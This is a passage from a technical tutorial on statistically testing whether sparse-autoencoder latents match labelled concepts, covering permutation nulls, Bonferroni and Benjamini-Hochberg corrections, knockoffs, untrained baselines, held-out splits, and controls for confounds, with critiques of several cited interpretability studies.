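This is 0.047 with 10,000 inputs, 0.15 with 1,000 and 0.33 with 200. An $r$ of 0.3 is therefore far beyond chance with 10,000 inputs but unremarkable with 200. With 200 inputs and independent tests, more than a quarter of screens with no real match would contain a pair with an $r$ beyond ±0.3.

The number of latents affects the cut-off much less. An autoencoder with 34 million latents would raise the cut-off for 10,000 inputs only from 0.047 to 0.063.

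### Latents that fire too rarely

These cut-offs assume that $r$ is normally distributed when latent and label are unrelated, which isn't true of latents that rarely fire. A latent that fires once has a 1 percent chance of firing in class E, which would give it an $r$ of 0.10. So if 1,000 of the 4,096 latents fire exactly once, about ten will clear the 0.047 cut-off by chance.

A hundred firings are still too few for class E. A latent that fires 100 times hits E once on average by chance, and six hits give it an $r$ of 0.051. Chance produces six hits about once in 2,000 times, which is about 200 times as often as the correction allows. If all 4,096 latents fired 100 times each, about two would pass the threshold for class E by chance.

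An exact calculation avoids the normal approximation. If a latent fires $k$ times, the probability that every firing lands in the class by chance is roughly $p^k$. To get below $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$, a latent needs at least 3 firings for class E, 6 for class D and 15 for class A. A latent with fewer firings can't pass the correction even if they all land in the class, so a researcher can drop it before the screen and have fewer tests to correct for.

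Small classes cause a similar problem for latents that fire often. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a random property that half of all inputs have. The probability that all $n$ members of a class have it, or that all of them lack it, is $2^{1-n}$. For a class of ten, that is 1 in 512, so about eight of 4,096 such properties would align perfectly with the class by chance. Checking the non-members can show that these alignments are accidental, since half of the non-members have the property too. Hackstein and Bender warn that this check is weak when the property is rare among non-members, as the firing of a sparse latent usually is.

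### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test replaces the assumed bell curve with a distribution computed from the data. For the whole screen, the procedure is:

1. Compute $r$ for all 20,480 pairs.
2. Shuffle the column of class labels, leaving the activations in place. Class sizes, firing rates and the correlations among latents all stay the same, but any link between activations and labels is now accidental.
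3. Recompute all 20,480 correlations and write down only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000.
5. Use the 95th percentile of the 1,000 maxima as the cut-off.

Taking the maximum accounts for the number of tests. If no latent-label pair is related, the highest real score is one more draw from the distribution of maxima, so it exceeds the cut-off 5 percent of the time. Unlike a Bonferroni cut-off, this one is lower when many latents are near-copies of one another, because the maxima are smaller. The method also works for mutual information, because the shuffled scores include the upward bias of the estimate.

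The p-value of a pair is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of maxima at least as large as its score}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}$$

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that we add the ones because the real arrangement of the labels is also one that chance could have produced. Without them, a score that no shuffle reached would get a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

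Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used a null of this kind. They compared a language model's answers to introspective questions with its answers to practical requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, to find latents that were more active on the introspective ones. In each of 200 shuffles, they recorded the largest difference in mean activation over all latents. These maxima averaged 1.43, while the largest real difference was 31.55. The p-value was 1/201, the smallest possible with 200 shuffles.

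Rare latents can inflate the largest shuffled correlation and so raise the cut-off for every latent. If 1,000 latents fire once each, nearly every shuffle puts at least one of those firings in class E, so the largest correlation is at least 0.10. The cut-off is then at least 0.10 even for latents that fire thousands of times, for which 0.047 would be enough. Requiring a minimum number of firings avoids this. A more thorough remedy is to convert each correlation to a p-value using the shuffled scores for the same latent and label, and record the smallest p-value in each shuffle instead of the largest $r$.

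### Inputs that belong together

Shuffling the labels is valid only if every order would be equally likely when the feature and the concept are unrelated. Tokens from the same document or frames from the same video break this condition because they aren't independent.

Suppose the 10,000 inputs are tokens from 200 documents of 50 tokens each, every document has one label, and a latent's activation hardly changes within a document. The data then contain only about 200 independent observations. Shuffling individual tokens gives a cut-off of about 0.047, but the correct cut-off is about 0.33, so many accidental matches would look overwhelmingly significant.

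If each document has a single label, the researcher can shuffle the labels between documents. If labels vary within a document, the researcher can shuffle long blocks of labels, or shift the label sequence by a random number of positions and move the labels that fall off the end to the start.

Sometimes the data can be grouped in more than one way. In *Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk* (2026), the observations are 480 person-smell pairs, and several people rated some of the same smells. One scheme shuffles values only among the smells that a single person rated, which preserves each person's way of using the scale. A separate test shuffles at the level of molecules. These test different hypotheses, so researchers have to decide which kind of chance result they want to rule out.

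Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen shuffled answers individually, although up to 100 came from each of only 40 prompts. If all answers to a prompt had the same activation, shuffling whole prompts would make the null distribution about ten times wider, with maxima around 14. Their 31.55 would probably still exceed those maxima, but a result near the original cut-off would not.

### A fluid simulation and a latent that tracks it

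The effect of shuffling is harder to dismiss in *Sparse probes and murky physics*. The study looked for physical quantities inside Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that predicts how fluids and similar materials move. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 22,528 latents on one of its middle layers. For one simulation of fluid layers sliding past each other, they computed enstrophy, a measure of total swirling, at each time step. They then calculated Spearman's correlation between enstrophy and each latent's summed activation.

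The best latent had a correlation of 0.85, with a conventional p-value of about $3 \times 10^{-31}$. Because they were testing 22,528 latents, the researchers didn't rely on p-values alone. They shuffled the enstrophy values 100 times and used the 99th percentile, 0.30, as their threshold. About 10 percent of latents exceeded it according to the text, or 6 percent according to a figure caption. They concluded that enstrophy doesn't distinguish well between latents.

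However, they shuffled individual time steps at random, even though successive states of a fluid depend strongly on each other. In this kind of flow, enstrophy mostly declines as the swirls dissipate. Any latent whose activity steadily rises or falls during the simulation will correlate with it, whatever the latent represents. Shuffling destroys the trend, so 0.30 is the correlation to expect between a latent and a scrambled series, and is a poor guide for two series that both drift. Many of the latents above the threshold may simply track elapsed time.

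Repeating the ranking supports this suspicion. The researchers apparently used enstrophy's rate of change, which removes much of the trend, and the best correlation fell to 0.50, barely above a threshold of 0.48.

The two thresholds are also hard to reconcile. Without ties, two series of the same length have the same set of ranks, so shuffling them should have given nearly equal thresholds. The p-value implies roughly 110 time steps. At that length, the 99th percentile of the absolute correlation should be about 0.25 for a single latent and about 0.45 for the largest among 22,528 independent latents. The 0.48 threshold is close to the value for the largest, but 0.30 seems too low. The 0.85 correlation exceeds both thresholds, but the share of "significant" latents could be considerably smaller under a higher threshold than 0.30.

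Other simulations would provide a better comparison. If a latent from this simulation correlates just as well with another simulation's enstrophy, the latent is probably following a decline common to both simulations.

### Accepting a known share of false matches

Avoiding even one false match is a strict standard for a screen whose purpose is to propose candidates. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false matches among those accepted. A researcher sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

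$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the tolerated share, and then accepts the first $k$ pairs. The logic is that a cut-off at $p_{(k)}$ lets through about $m\,p_{(k)}$ pairs by chance, and the condition keeps this number below a fraction $\alpha$ of the $k$ accepted.

If 200 of the 20,480 pairs have p-values below 0.00049, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure accepts all 200 at $\alpha = 0.05$, and the expected number of false positives among them is at most ten. The cut-off on $r$ is then about 0.035 with 10,000 inputs and 0.25 with 200, compared with 0.047 and 0.33 under Bonferroni. The standard guarantee on the false discovery rate holds for independent tests and some forms of positive dependence.

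The 5 percent applies to the whole list, and the weakest matches in it are the most likely to be false. Easy matches also make the cut-off less strict for the others. The main latent contributes four accepted pairs because its negative correlations with A, B and C are also significant, although only its match with D is of interest. It is better to test only for positive correlations.

The procedure is awkward to combine with shuffling because a p-value computed from a pair's own 1,000 shuffles can't be smaller than 1/1,001, so nothing passes unless at least 410 pairs reach that minimum. *LaVCa* (2025), a study that writes captions for small volumes of the visual cortex, solves this by pooling the shuffled correlations from all volumes into one null distribution before applying Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.05. This lowers the smallest possible p-value from about 1/1,000 to about 1/(1,000 × the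 number of volumes). Pooling makes sense if every volume has the same null distribution. But a sparse latent's null distribution depends on how often it fires, so one would have to pool within groups of latents with similar firing rates.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs also limit the false discovery rate, but without p-values. For each latent, the researcher generates a fake copy that correlates with the other latents just as the original does but contains no additional information about the label. A classifier then receives originals and copies together. Let $\beta_j$ be its weight on latent $j$ and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. The statistic is

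$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, the classifier is as likely to prefer the copy as the original, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents at or below $-\tau$ therefore estimates how many useless ones are at or above $\tau$. The method selects all latents with $W_j \ge \tau$, using the smallest $\tau$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -\tau\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge \tau\}} \le \alpha$$

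Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this method to a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents on layer 3 of the small language model Pythia-70M. The labels marked 4,096 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The method needed more sentences than latents, so he kept only the 512 latents with the highest average activation. With a target of 10 percent false discoveries, $\tau$ was 0.158 and the method selected 129 latents. The formula implies that at most 11 latents fell at or below −0.158.

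The guarantee requires that swapping any latent with its copy leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a multivariate normal distribution with the same estimated covariances. One of his top latents is zero on all but 5.2 percent of sentences, while a normally distributed copy has a different value on every sentence. Swapping the two would change the joint distribution, so the 10 percent is only a target. Enkhbayar mentions the normal approximation in his abstract, but claims in his list of contributions that the method doesn't assume normality.

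He also concludes that about 75 percent of the latents he examined carry no signal about sentiment. The method can't establish this, because it limits false matches among the latents it selects but not the number of real matches it rejects. It tests whether a latent adds information that the other 511 lack. Two identical copies of the main latent would each have an $r$ of 0.79 with class D, but the classifier could divide the weight between them, and the method might then select neither.

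Enkhbayar reports that the average $W$ of selected latents is 5.4 times the average size of $W$ among rejected ones, and he takes this as evidence of a clear separation. But selecting on $W$ guarantees some separation. The top quarter of normally distributed noise would show a ratio of about 2, and he cites 2 to 3 as the usual threshold for a meaningful result. The experiment also used only one random seed, and he reports the classifier's accuracy, 77.4 percent, only on the training sentences. Knockoffs remain promising for this problem, but they would require knockoff copies that are mostly zero.

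### Untrained autoencoders and untrained models

A feature can match a label far better than chance even if the autoencoder's training contributed nothing to that match. An autoencoder with random weights computes random mixtures of the model's activations, and some of those will track a label because the activations contain information about it. Shuffling the labels can't reveal this because the feature and the label really are related.

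Larger autoencoders also have more latents to choose from, so the best match scores higher by chance. With 200 inputs and latents unrelated to the label, the best $r$ averages about 0.18 among 128 latents and 0.25 among 4,096. Klotz and colleagues measured this effect on real image data by matching yes/no attributes to the latents of an untrained autoencoder. The average F1 of the best matches rose steadily from 128 to 4,096 latents, on both of their data sets and with both image models.

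They therefore subtract the untrained autoencoder's score from the trained one's, using the same size and the same matching method:

$$\Delta = F_1(\text{trained}) - F_1(\text{untrained})$$

On the bird photographs, matching by activation strength instead of by firing, with one latent allowed per attribute, gave results below the untrained baseline. The earlier comparison of 2,048 latents with 64 neurons in the film recommender would have been more informative if it had also included an untrained autoencoder with 2,048 latents.

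Klotz and colleagues also checked which evaluation scores distinguish a trained autoencoder from an untrained one and from random activations. Their matching scores did, both for single latents and for groups of latents, as did their test with edited images, whose score fell to nearly zero without training. A score for how similar a latent's top images are to one another hardly changed on either data set. A score based on training a predictor to relate latents to attributes distinguished the conditions on everyday scenes but not on birds. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on how well the latents preserve the neighbourhoods of the original activations.

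Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set a harder test by freezing only part of the autoencoder at random values and training the rest. One version fixed the encoder weights, another fixed the decoder, and a third let each decoder direction move only a limited distance from its random start. On language models, their baselines came close to full training:

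| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labels from a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results look worse for sparse autoencoders than those of Klotz and colleagues, but the baselines are also stronger. The third version lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, which allows considerable learning. For correlations with labels, the frozen encoder is the most relevant control because it fixes in advance which inputs tend to activate each latent.

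One can also leave the model itself untrained. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on randomly initialised language models can get interpretability scores surprisingly close to those from trained models. In *SAEBench* (2025), classifiers on a model's activations reached 94 percent accuracy when the model was trained and 84 percent when it was random. Evidently, most of the information the classifiers needed was in the words of the text, and even a random network preserves some of it.

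The right comparison depends on the claim:

| Comparison | What a higher score supports |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Latent and label are related in these data |
| Untrained autoencoder of equal size | The autoencoder's training improved the match |
| Autoencoder trained on an untrained model | The match depends on something the model learned |

### Fixed cut-offs in published work

Researchers who match latents to labels often avoid a fixed cut-off. Klenitskiy and colleagues report the best latent for each genre regardless of its correlation, and Klotz and colleagues average F1 over all attributes.

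The meaning of a fixed threshold depends on the setting. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) treat latents from two autoencoders as the same feature if their activations have a correlation of at least 0.7 or their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They took this threshold from earlier work and also give results for others. It is reasonable for comparing two measurements of the same thing, but as a standard for matching latents to labels, it would reject the best latent for every film genre except Horror.

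The overlap of 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required of a detector sounds lenient. But they kept only the top 0.5 percent of each unit's activations, and the expected overlap of an unrelated unit can't exceed its firing rate, 0.005. Their cut-off was at least eight times the chance level. For whole inputs and latents that fire more often, the chance level is much higher:

| Score of a latent unrelated to the class | Class A | Class D | Class E |
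|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| F1, if it fires on 10% of inputs | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| F1, if it always fires | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Overlap, if it fires on 10% of inputs | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Overlap, if it always fires | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

With an F1 cut-off of 0.5, a latent that fires on every input would count as a match for class A. The latent that fires on 80 percent of class E and 2 percent of everything else would not count as a match for class E, because its F1 is 0.42.

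No single threshold works for all classes and purposes, but a researcher can justify a particular one. If the aim is a shortlist for closer examination, the top 50 pairs that pass the cut-off for chance are enough. If the aim is to publish names, minimum values for precision and recall are easiest to defend because readers can see what they imply. A researcher can also require a latent to reach a certain fraction of the score achieved by a classifier trained on the labels. In the film recommender, the best latents reached about 60 percent of the classifier's mean correlation of 0.7.

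The threshold should be set before anyone sees the scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* does this where only a few permutations of the data are possible. It requires the effect size to exceed a preset threshold and uses the permutation test only to corroborate the result.

### Why the best latent's score shrinks on new data

The highest score among thousands of latents is usually inflated by sampling error, because picking the highest favours latents whose errors happen to be positive. Suppose 100 latents all have a true correlation of 0.40 with a class, and measuring them on 200 inputs gives each an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.06. The largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5 standard deviations, so the top latent will have an observed $r$ of about 0.55. On new inputs, its $r$ will fall to about 0.40. With 10,000 inputs, the highest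 observed $r$ would be only about 0.42, so this inflation is mostly a problem for small samples and rare classes.

The remedy is to choose the latent and its settings on one part of the data and score it on another. Any choice based on scores should use only the first part, including the choice of pooling rule, bins and firing threshold. When Peng, Kleinberg and Garg look for latents that match prefixes, places and species, they pick the latent and its threshold by F1 on a training split and report F1 on a test split. Using inputs that the autoencoder never saw isn't enough if the same inputs are used to pick the latent and score it. Klenitskiy and colleagues used held-out viewers, but they seem to have picked each genre's latent by the same correlations they report.

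Splitting the data makes estimates less precise. Halving the invented data set leaves 50 members of class E in each part, and a recall of 0.80 estimated from 50 members has a margin of error of about ±0.11. But splitting also reduces the number of tests. If only the best latent for each of the five classes goes on to the second half, the correction is for five tests instead of 20,480. For a data set of 200 inputs, this lowers the Bonferroni cut-off from 0.33 on all 200 to 0.26 on the second 100, although choosing the right latent from only the first 100 is harder.

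Like shuffling, the split has to keep related inputs together. If tokens from one document end up in both halves, the second half partly repeats the first, and the score falls less than it would on independent data.

A researcher can also check whether the choice of latent is stable. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen resampled their data with replacement 500 times, ranked all latents each time and recorded how often each one reached the top 50. If the best latent for a class changes from sample to sample, the researcher can't tell from the data which of several similar latents to name after the class, even if each would pass on held-out inputs.

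## Checking whether the label stands in for something else

A latent can match a label, and be wrongly named after it, because it responds to a confound, which is another property that occurs with the label in the data. Significance tests, shuffled labels and held-out data don't catch this error, because they guard against matches that arose by chance and the latent's association with the label is real.

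### A latent for long documents

Suppose the 10,000 inputs are documents, and long documents make up 80 percent of class D and 20 percent of the rest:

| | Class D | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 800 | 1,800 |
| Short | 200 | 7,200 |

One latent fires on every long document and on no short one, whatever the class. Its firing rate is 0.26, so its correlation with D is $0.6 \times 0.3/0.439 = 0.41$, and its mutual information with D is 0.10 bits. The association disappears once length is held fixed. Among long documents, the latent fires on members and non-members alike, and among short documents it is silent on both. (With a little random variation in the activations to make $r$ defined, it would be 0 in both groups.)

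The $t$ value for this match is 45. With ten times as many documents, it would be 142, but $r$ would still be 0.41. The match would also remain significant at a stricter level, and a second half of the data would give almost the same score.

When a yes/no confound completely explains a match, the latent's correlation with the label equals the latent's correlation with the confound multiplied by the confound's correlation with the label. The latent therefore can't correlate with the label more strongly than the confound does. Length correlates with class D at 0.41, so length alone can't explain the main latent's correlation of 0.79.

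Adding non-members lowers a confounded latent's score but doesn't eliminate it. Hackstein and Bender trained classifiers on tissue images in which one hospital supplied 90 percent of the 100 images in the small class and 10 percent of those in the large class. Performance improved as they enlarged the large class, then dropped when that class was 30 times the size of the small one. A latent that perfectly identified that hospital's images would have a correlation of 0.80 with the small class if the classes were equal in size, and 0.43 at 30 to 1.

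Kantamneni and colleagues found latents of this kind by reading descriptions of the best latent for each of their tasks. The best latent for identifying headlines published during the Obama administration responded to strings of numbers and had an AUROC of 0.78. A latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUROC of 0.82. Their classifiers used only the last token of each text, and the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. The latent had picked up this quirk of the dataset. An ordinary classifier on the model's activations also relied on punctuation, so the problem isn't specific to sparse autoencoders.

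### How "the rest" decides the name

One-versus-rest labels can create a similar error even when no outside property is involved. A latent that fires on all of D and E and on nothing else has a correlation of 0.95 with D and 0.29 with E, so a researcher who takes the highest score will call it a D latent. The latent responds to both classes equally, and D scores higher only because it has ten times as many members.

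The name also depends on which other classes happen to be in the data. Suppose someone adds a class F of 2,000 inputs, and the latent fires on all of those as well:

| Classes in the data | r with D | r with E | r with F |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.95 | 0.29 | |
| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | | |
| A, B, C, E | | 1.00 | |
| A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

The same latent is a perfect D latent, a perfect E latent or a fairly good F latent, depending on the collection. If the data contained only D and E, the latent would be constant and have no correlation.

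Testing the class against its nearest neighbours one at a time solves this problem. In these tests, the latent above separates D perfectly from each of A, B and C but not at all from E, so "D or E" is the better name. Only the shortlisted pairs need this check, not all 20,480. For each one, a researcher can list the latent's firing rate in every class, then test the named class against the two or three classes with the next-highest rates and any others that resemble it in meaning.

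AUROC suits these pairwise tests better than correlation. For the main latent, AUROC is 0.89 for D against either A or E, while $r$ is 0.82 against A and 0.50 against the much smaller E. The test can only separate D from labelled classes.

### Stratifying

The most direct way to check a measured confound is to divide the inputs into strata, which are groups with similar values of the confound, and compute the score in each. To summarize the results, one can take the difference in mean activation between inputs with and without the label in each stratum, then average these differences weighted by stratum size. The check is easy to interpret and also shows whether a latent tracks the label in some strata but not others.

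Stratification assumes that the researcher has measured the confound and that little of its variation remains inside a stratum. Two strata for length may be too coarse. For example, another latent might fire only on very long documents, which make up half of the long documents in D and a quarter of the long ones elsewhere. Its correlation with D among long documents would be 0.25, even though it also responds only to length. Narrower strata would fix that, but each would hold fewer inputs. Dividing five confounds into three levels each gives 243 strata, more than twice the number of members in class E.

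### Matching, and a test on neutrinos

Matching avoids a grid of strata by pairing each member of the class with a non-member that has similar values on the nuisance variables, the properties the researcher wants to rule out. The researcher drops inputs without a partner and recomputes the score on the remaining pairs. In the document example, matching pairs the 800 long and 200 short members of D with 800 long and 200 short non-members. The length latent then fires equally often in both groups, and its AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.50. AUROC is again the better score to compare, because matching has changed the class share from 10 to 50 percent.

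Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, required this check before naming any latent. Their model reconstructs the direction of neutrinos from light pulses in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents on the model's final layer. One label was event quality. Some pulses carry an auxiliary flag, which means the detector didn't read them out in full and they are more likely to be noise. An event is "clean" if auxiliary pulses make up less than 5 percent of both its pulses and its total charge.

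A million simulated events were divided into separate sets for training the autoencoder, checking its reconstructions, discovering candidate latents (7 percent), testing them (6 percent) and later intervening on the model. A primary candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set. It also had to remain predictive of the label after events were matched on pulse count, total charge, number of non-auxiliary pulses and the neutrino's two direction angles. These rules were fixed before the held-out evaluation, and no latents were reselected afterwards.

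The leading latent's AUROC was 0.913 on the discovery set and 0.911 on the test set, so chance did not visibly affect its score. After matching on the nuisance variables, the lowest AUROC was 0.79, so those variables accounted for some of the original separation, but much of it remained.

Events dominated by auxiliary pulses also tend to be dimmer, so a latent that separates them from clean events could be tracking quality, brightness or both. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues therefore compared bright and dim events within the clean class. The latent separated those too, with an AUROC of 0.82, and they renamed it "bright-clean". Applying the nearest-class test described above to subgroups in this way holds quality roughly fixed, but bright events presumably also have more pulses, so the test doesn't show whether the latent tracks charge or pulse count.

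Most of the other candidates failed. Here are some from the discovery set:

| Latent | Positive class | AUROC | Lowest after matching | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Clean | 0.91 | 0.82 | Primary |
| 1006 | Clean | 0.70 | 0.70 | Secondary |
| 751 | Clean | 0.63 | 0.55 | Rejected |
| 946 | Clean | 0.60 | 0.51 | Rejected |
| 195 | Auxiliary-dominated | 0.83 | 0.83 | Primary |

Latent 946's strongest activations are misleading on their own. Clean events were 15 times as common among its top 1 percent of activations as in the data overall, but after matching, the latent predicted the label no better than chance.

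Averages over bins would have been even more misleading. When the researchers divided events into ten bins by auxiliary fraction, the bin averages of 329 latents rose or fell almost steadily with that fraction (absolute rank correlation of at least 0.85), but they validated only three latents in that layer. For one dense latent, mean activation rose strongly with charge across bins, but the rank correlation across single events was 0.05.

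Matching can also raise a score. On the test set, latent 1006 rose from 0.69 to 0.84 after matching, which would happen if differences in the nuisance variables had been hiding part of its response. But its score didn't change on the discovery set, and such a large difference between two random splits makes both matched scores look less reliable.

The study also ran into the main weakness of matching: it can remove the concept itself. Two events with the same pulse count and the same number of non-auxiliary pulses must have the same auxiliary fraction, which is part of the definition of the classes. For the auxiliary-dominated class, no scheme that included the number of non-auxiliary pulses produced usable pairs. Candidates only had to survive the schemes that could be evaluated, so none could be rejected by a scheme without pairs. The same constraint applies to the clean class, so either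 its pairs were only loosely alike on these counts, or the 0.79 comes from a scheme that left one of them out.

When only some inputs can be paired, the result holds only for those inputs. A report should therefore give the number of pairs and describe the unpaired inputs.

### Partial correlation

Partial correlation keeps all the inputs and removes the confound by calculation. It is the correlation between what remains of the activation $x$ and of the label $y$ after a straight-line prediction from the confound $z$:

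$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{1-r_{xz}^2}\,\sqrt{1-r_{yz}^2}}$$

A noisier length latent might fire on 90 percent of long documents and 5 percent of short ones. Its correlation would be 0.84 with length and 0.34 with class D. Length has a correlation of 0.41 with D, and $0.84 \times 0.41 = 0.34$, so the numerator of the partial correlation between the latent and D, controlling for length, would be zero.

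Nerrise, Yin and colleagues (*GeoSAE*, 2026) used the rank version of this formula to name latents of a brain-scan model. Age correlates with almost every clinical variable in their data, so without a correction for age, nearly every latent looked related to Alzheimer's disease. They therefore controlled for age by computing each latent's partial Spearman correlation with diagnosis, sex, a genetic risk factor and several other illnesses. After correcting for the number of tests, they named each latent after the category of the variable with the strongest significant correlation. They labeled latents that correlated only with age "aging."

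Some evidence supports the names. A small set of the named latents predicted which patients with mild impairment would go on to develop Alzheimer's, with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas latents named after other illnesses did no better than chance. But the formula controls only for age. Nerrise and colleagues mention scanner artefacts as another possible explanation for such latents, and the correction would miss any artefacts that don't correlate with age. Their main data set also has 13,218 scans from only 1,974 people, so p-values that treated the scans as independent would be too small.

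Partial correlation also assumes that the latent and the label are each linearly related to length, an assumption that can fail. Suppose 80 percent of class D documents are of medium length, with 10 percent short and 10 percent long, while the other classes are 20 percent medium, 40 percent short and 40 percent long. A latent that fires on every medium document has a correlation of 0.41 with D. If length is coded as 1, 2 and 3, neither the latent nor the class correlates with it, so the partial correlation is also 0.41. Using ranks instead doesn't help, because the relation with length rises and then falls.

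Adjustment can also remove too much. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a related method, which forces a model's predictions to be uncorrelated with a confound, discards everything in the signal that the confound can predict. This includes parts that belong to the effect of interest, which in medicine may be causal information. When the confound and the outcome are closely related, accuracy can collapse.

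Controlling for part of a concept can also lower a latent's correlation with that concept. Suppose class D consists of contracts, and a researcher controls for a count of legal terms that has a correlation of 0.95 with D. If the main latent depends on the vocabulary only through the class, its correlation with D falls from 0.79 to 0.37. Legal vocabulary is part of what makes a text a contract, so the lower figure is no reason to doubt the latent's name.

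Correlations can't settle which variables to control for. *Glyph* (2026), a system for interpreting clinical data, adjusts each association for six standard patient variables, such as age and smoking, and up to ten others that it selects automatically. To avoid adjusting for consequences of the outcome, its developers excluded candidates with a correlation of 0.35 or more. They chose that threshold by inspection and call it a heuristic, because a confound, a step on the causal path and a second measurement of the same thing can all have the same correlation. The same rule, applied to correlations with the class, would have excluded document length, which was the confound and had a correlation of 0.41. Knowledge of how the inputs were produced is a better basis for the choice, and a researcher who lacks it can report the score with and without the doubtful variable.

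### Conditional mutual information

Conditional mutual information is the average of the mutual information within each stratum, weighted by the stratum's share of the inputs:

$$I(X;Y \mid Z) = \sum_z p(z)\,I(X;Y \mid Z=z)$$

Conditional mutual information doesn't assume a linear relationship. For the latent that fires on medium-length documents, mutual information with the label is 0.10 bits, but it drops to zero after conditioning on the three length groups.

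Stratifying increases the upward bias of the mutual information estimate, because every stratum has its own table of counts. With two activation bins, the simple formula gives a negligible bias without strata but 0.018 bits with 243 strata. With 20 bins and the same strata, it would give 0.33 bits, which is most of class D's entropy of 0.47 bits, but the counts are then too small for the formula to be reliable. Shuffling labels within each stratum estimates the chance level better, because it preserves the link between confound and label. The same shuffle gives a null distribution for partial correlation or the stratified difference in means.

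Conditioning can also increase the score. Suppose half of every class is long, and a latent fires on the long members of D and the short non-members. It fires on half of each group, so $r$ and mutual information are both zero. But once length is known, whether the latent fires determines membership in D, and the conditional score is the full 0.47 bits. It would still be wrong to call this a D latent, because it doesn't fire on half of D's members. The conditional score should therefore appear next to the ordinary one.

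### Inputs that differ only in the concept

The four checks above work only for confounds that someone has measured. A paired-input test changes the concept and keeps the rest of the input the same, including properties that no one has measured. If the latent's activation changes with the concept, the latent responds to the concept or to something else the edit changed.

Pairs of texts that differ in only one concept are relatively easy to write for grammar. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) uses sentence beginnings such as "The parents near the cars" and "The parent near the cars", which differ by one letter and need different verb forms. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) tests 27 concepts with word pairs such as "accept" and "accepts", but emphasises that pairs are hard to construct for natural language in general. It is hard to see what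 edit would change only sarcasm or only legal relevance.

When exact pairs are unavailable, near pairs can be used instead. Two handwritten digits, for example, never differ only in which digit they are, because stroke width and style also vary. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) therefore pairs images of one digit with images of another to minimize the total distance between their embeddings, the model's internal representations. This assumes that images with close embeddings are similar in everything except the target. Paired images could still differ in a property that the model represents only weakly, so the method in effect matches on a set of nuisance variables without listing them.

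Another check is to edit the suspected confound and leave the concept unchanged. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* for latents that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. Reasoning traces are full of words like "wait" and "therefore", so a latent that responds to those words would pass any test that compares the two kinds of text. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they took the 100 latents with the largest standardised difference in means and inserted a few of each latent's most activating words into text without reasoning.

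Inserting words activated between 45 and 90 percent of the latents. For the rest, a language model wrote non-reasoning texts that activated them and reworded reasoning texts so that they no longer did. None of the latents met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning latent. Those criteria are strict, and each latent was classified by the strongest effect among several ways of inserting words, which makes a positive result more likely. Still, the finding casts doubt on labels based only on a contrast, including the "reasoning" label for the latent that He and colleagues found by comparing prompts.

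Ma and colleagues also suggest why sparse autoencoders might favour such cues. In their simplified model, a reasoning text combines a fixed component, the cue, with a component that varies from text to text and is spread over many directions. A sparsity penalty removes small activations, and the spread-out component produces only small activations, while the cue easily survives. Under their bound, if the autoencoder can keep at most 48 percent of the spread-out component's energy, spreading it over nine times as many directions lowers that limit to 0.3 percent. The model leaves out how an autoencoder learns, so it makes the effect plausible without showing how large it is in practice.

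Translation is a paired test in the other direction, since it changes the words and keeps the meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues tested a latent that detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English sentences but 0.64 in French translations. They also tried the phrase in 15 other languages, and the latent was most active on the English version and did not activate on the French one. The label "the English phrase 'living room'" therefore describes the latent better than "living rooms" does.

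Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues also edited their neutrino events. Adding artificial auxiliary pulses raised the auxiliary latent and lowered the bright-clean latent. Removing pulses at random also lowered the bright-clean latent, as expected from its name.

### Edited photographs

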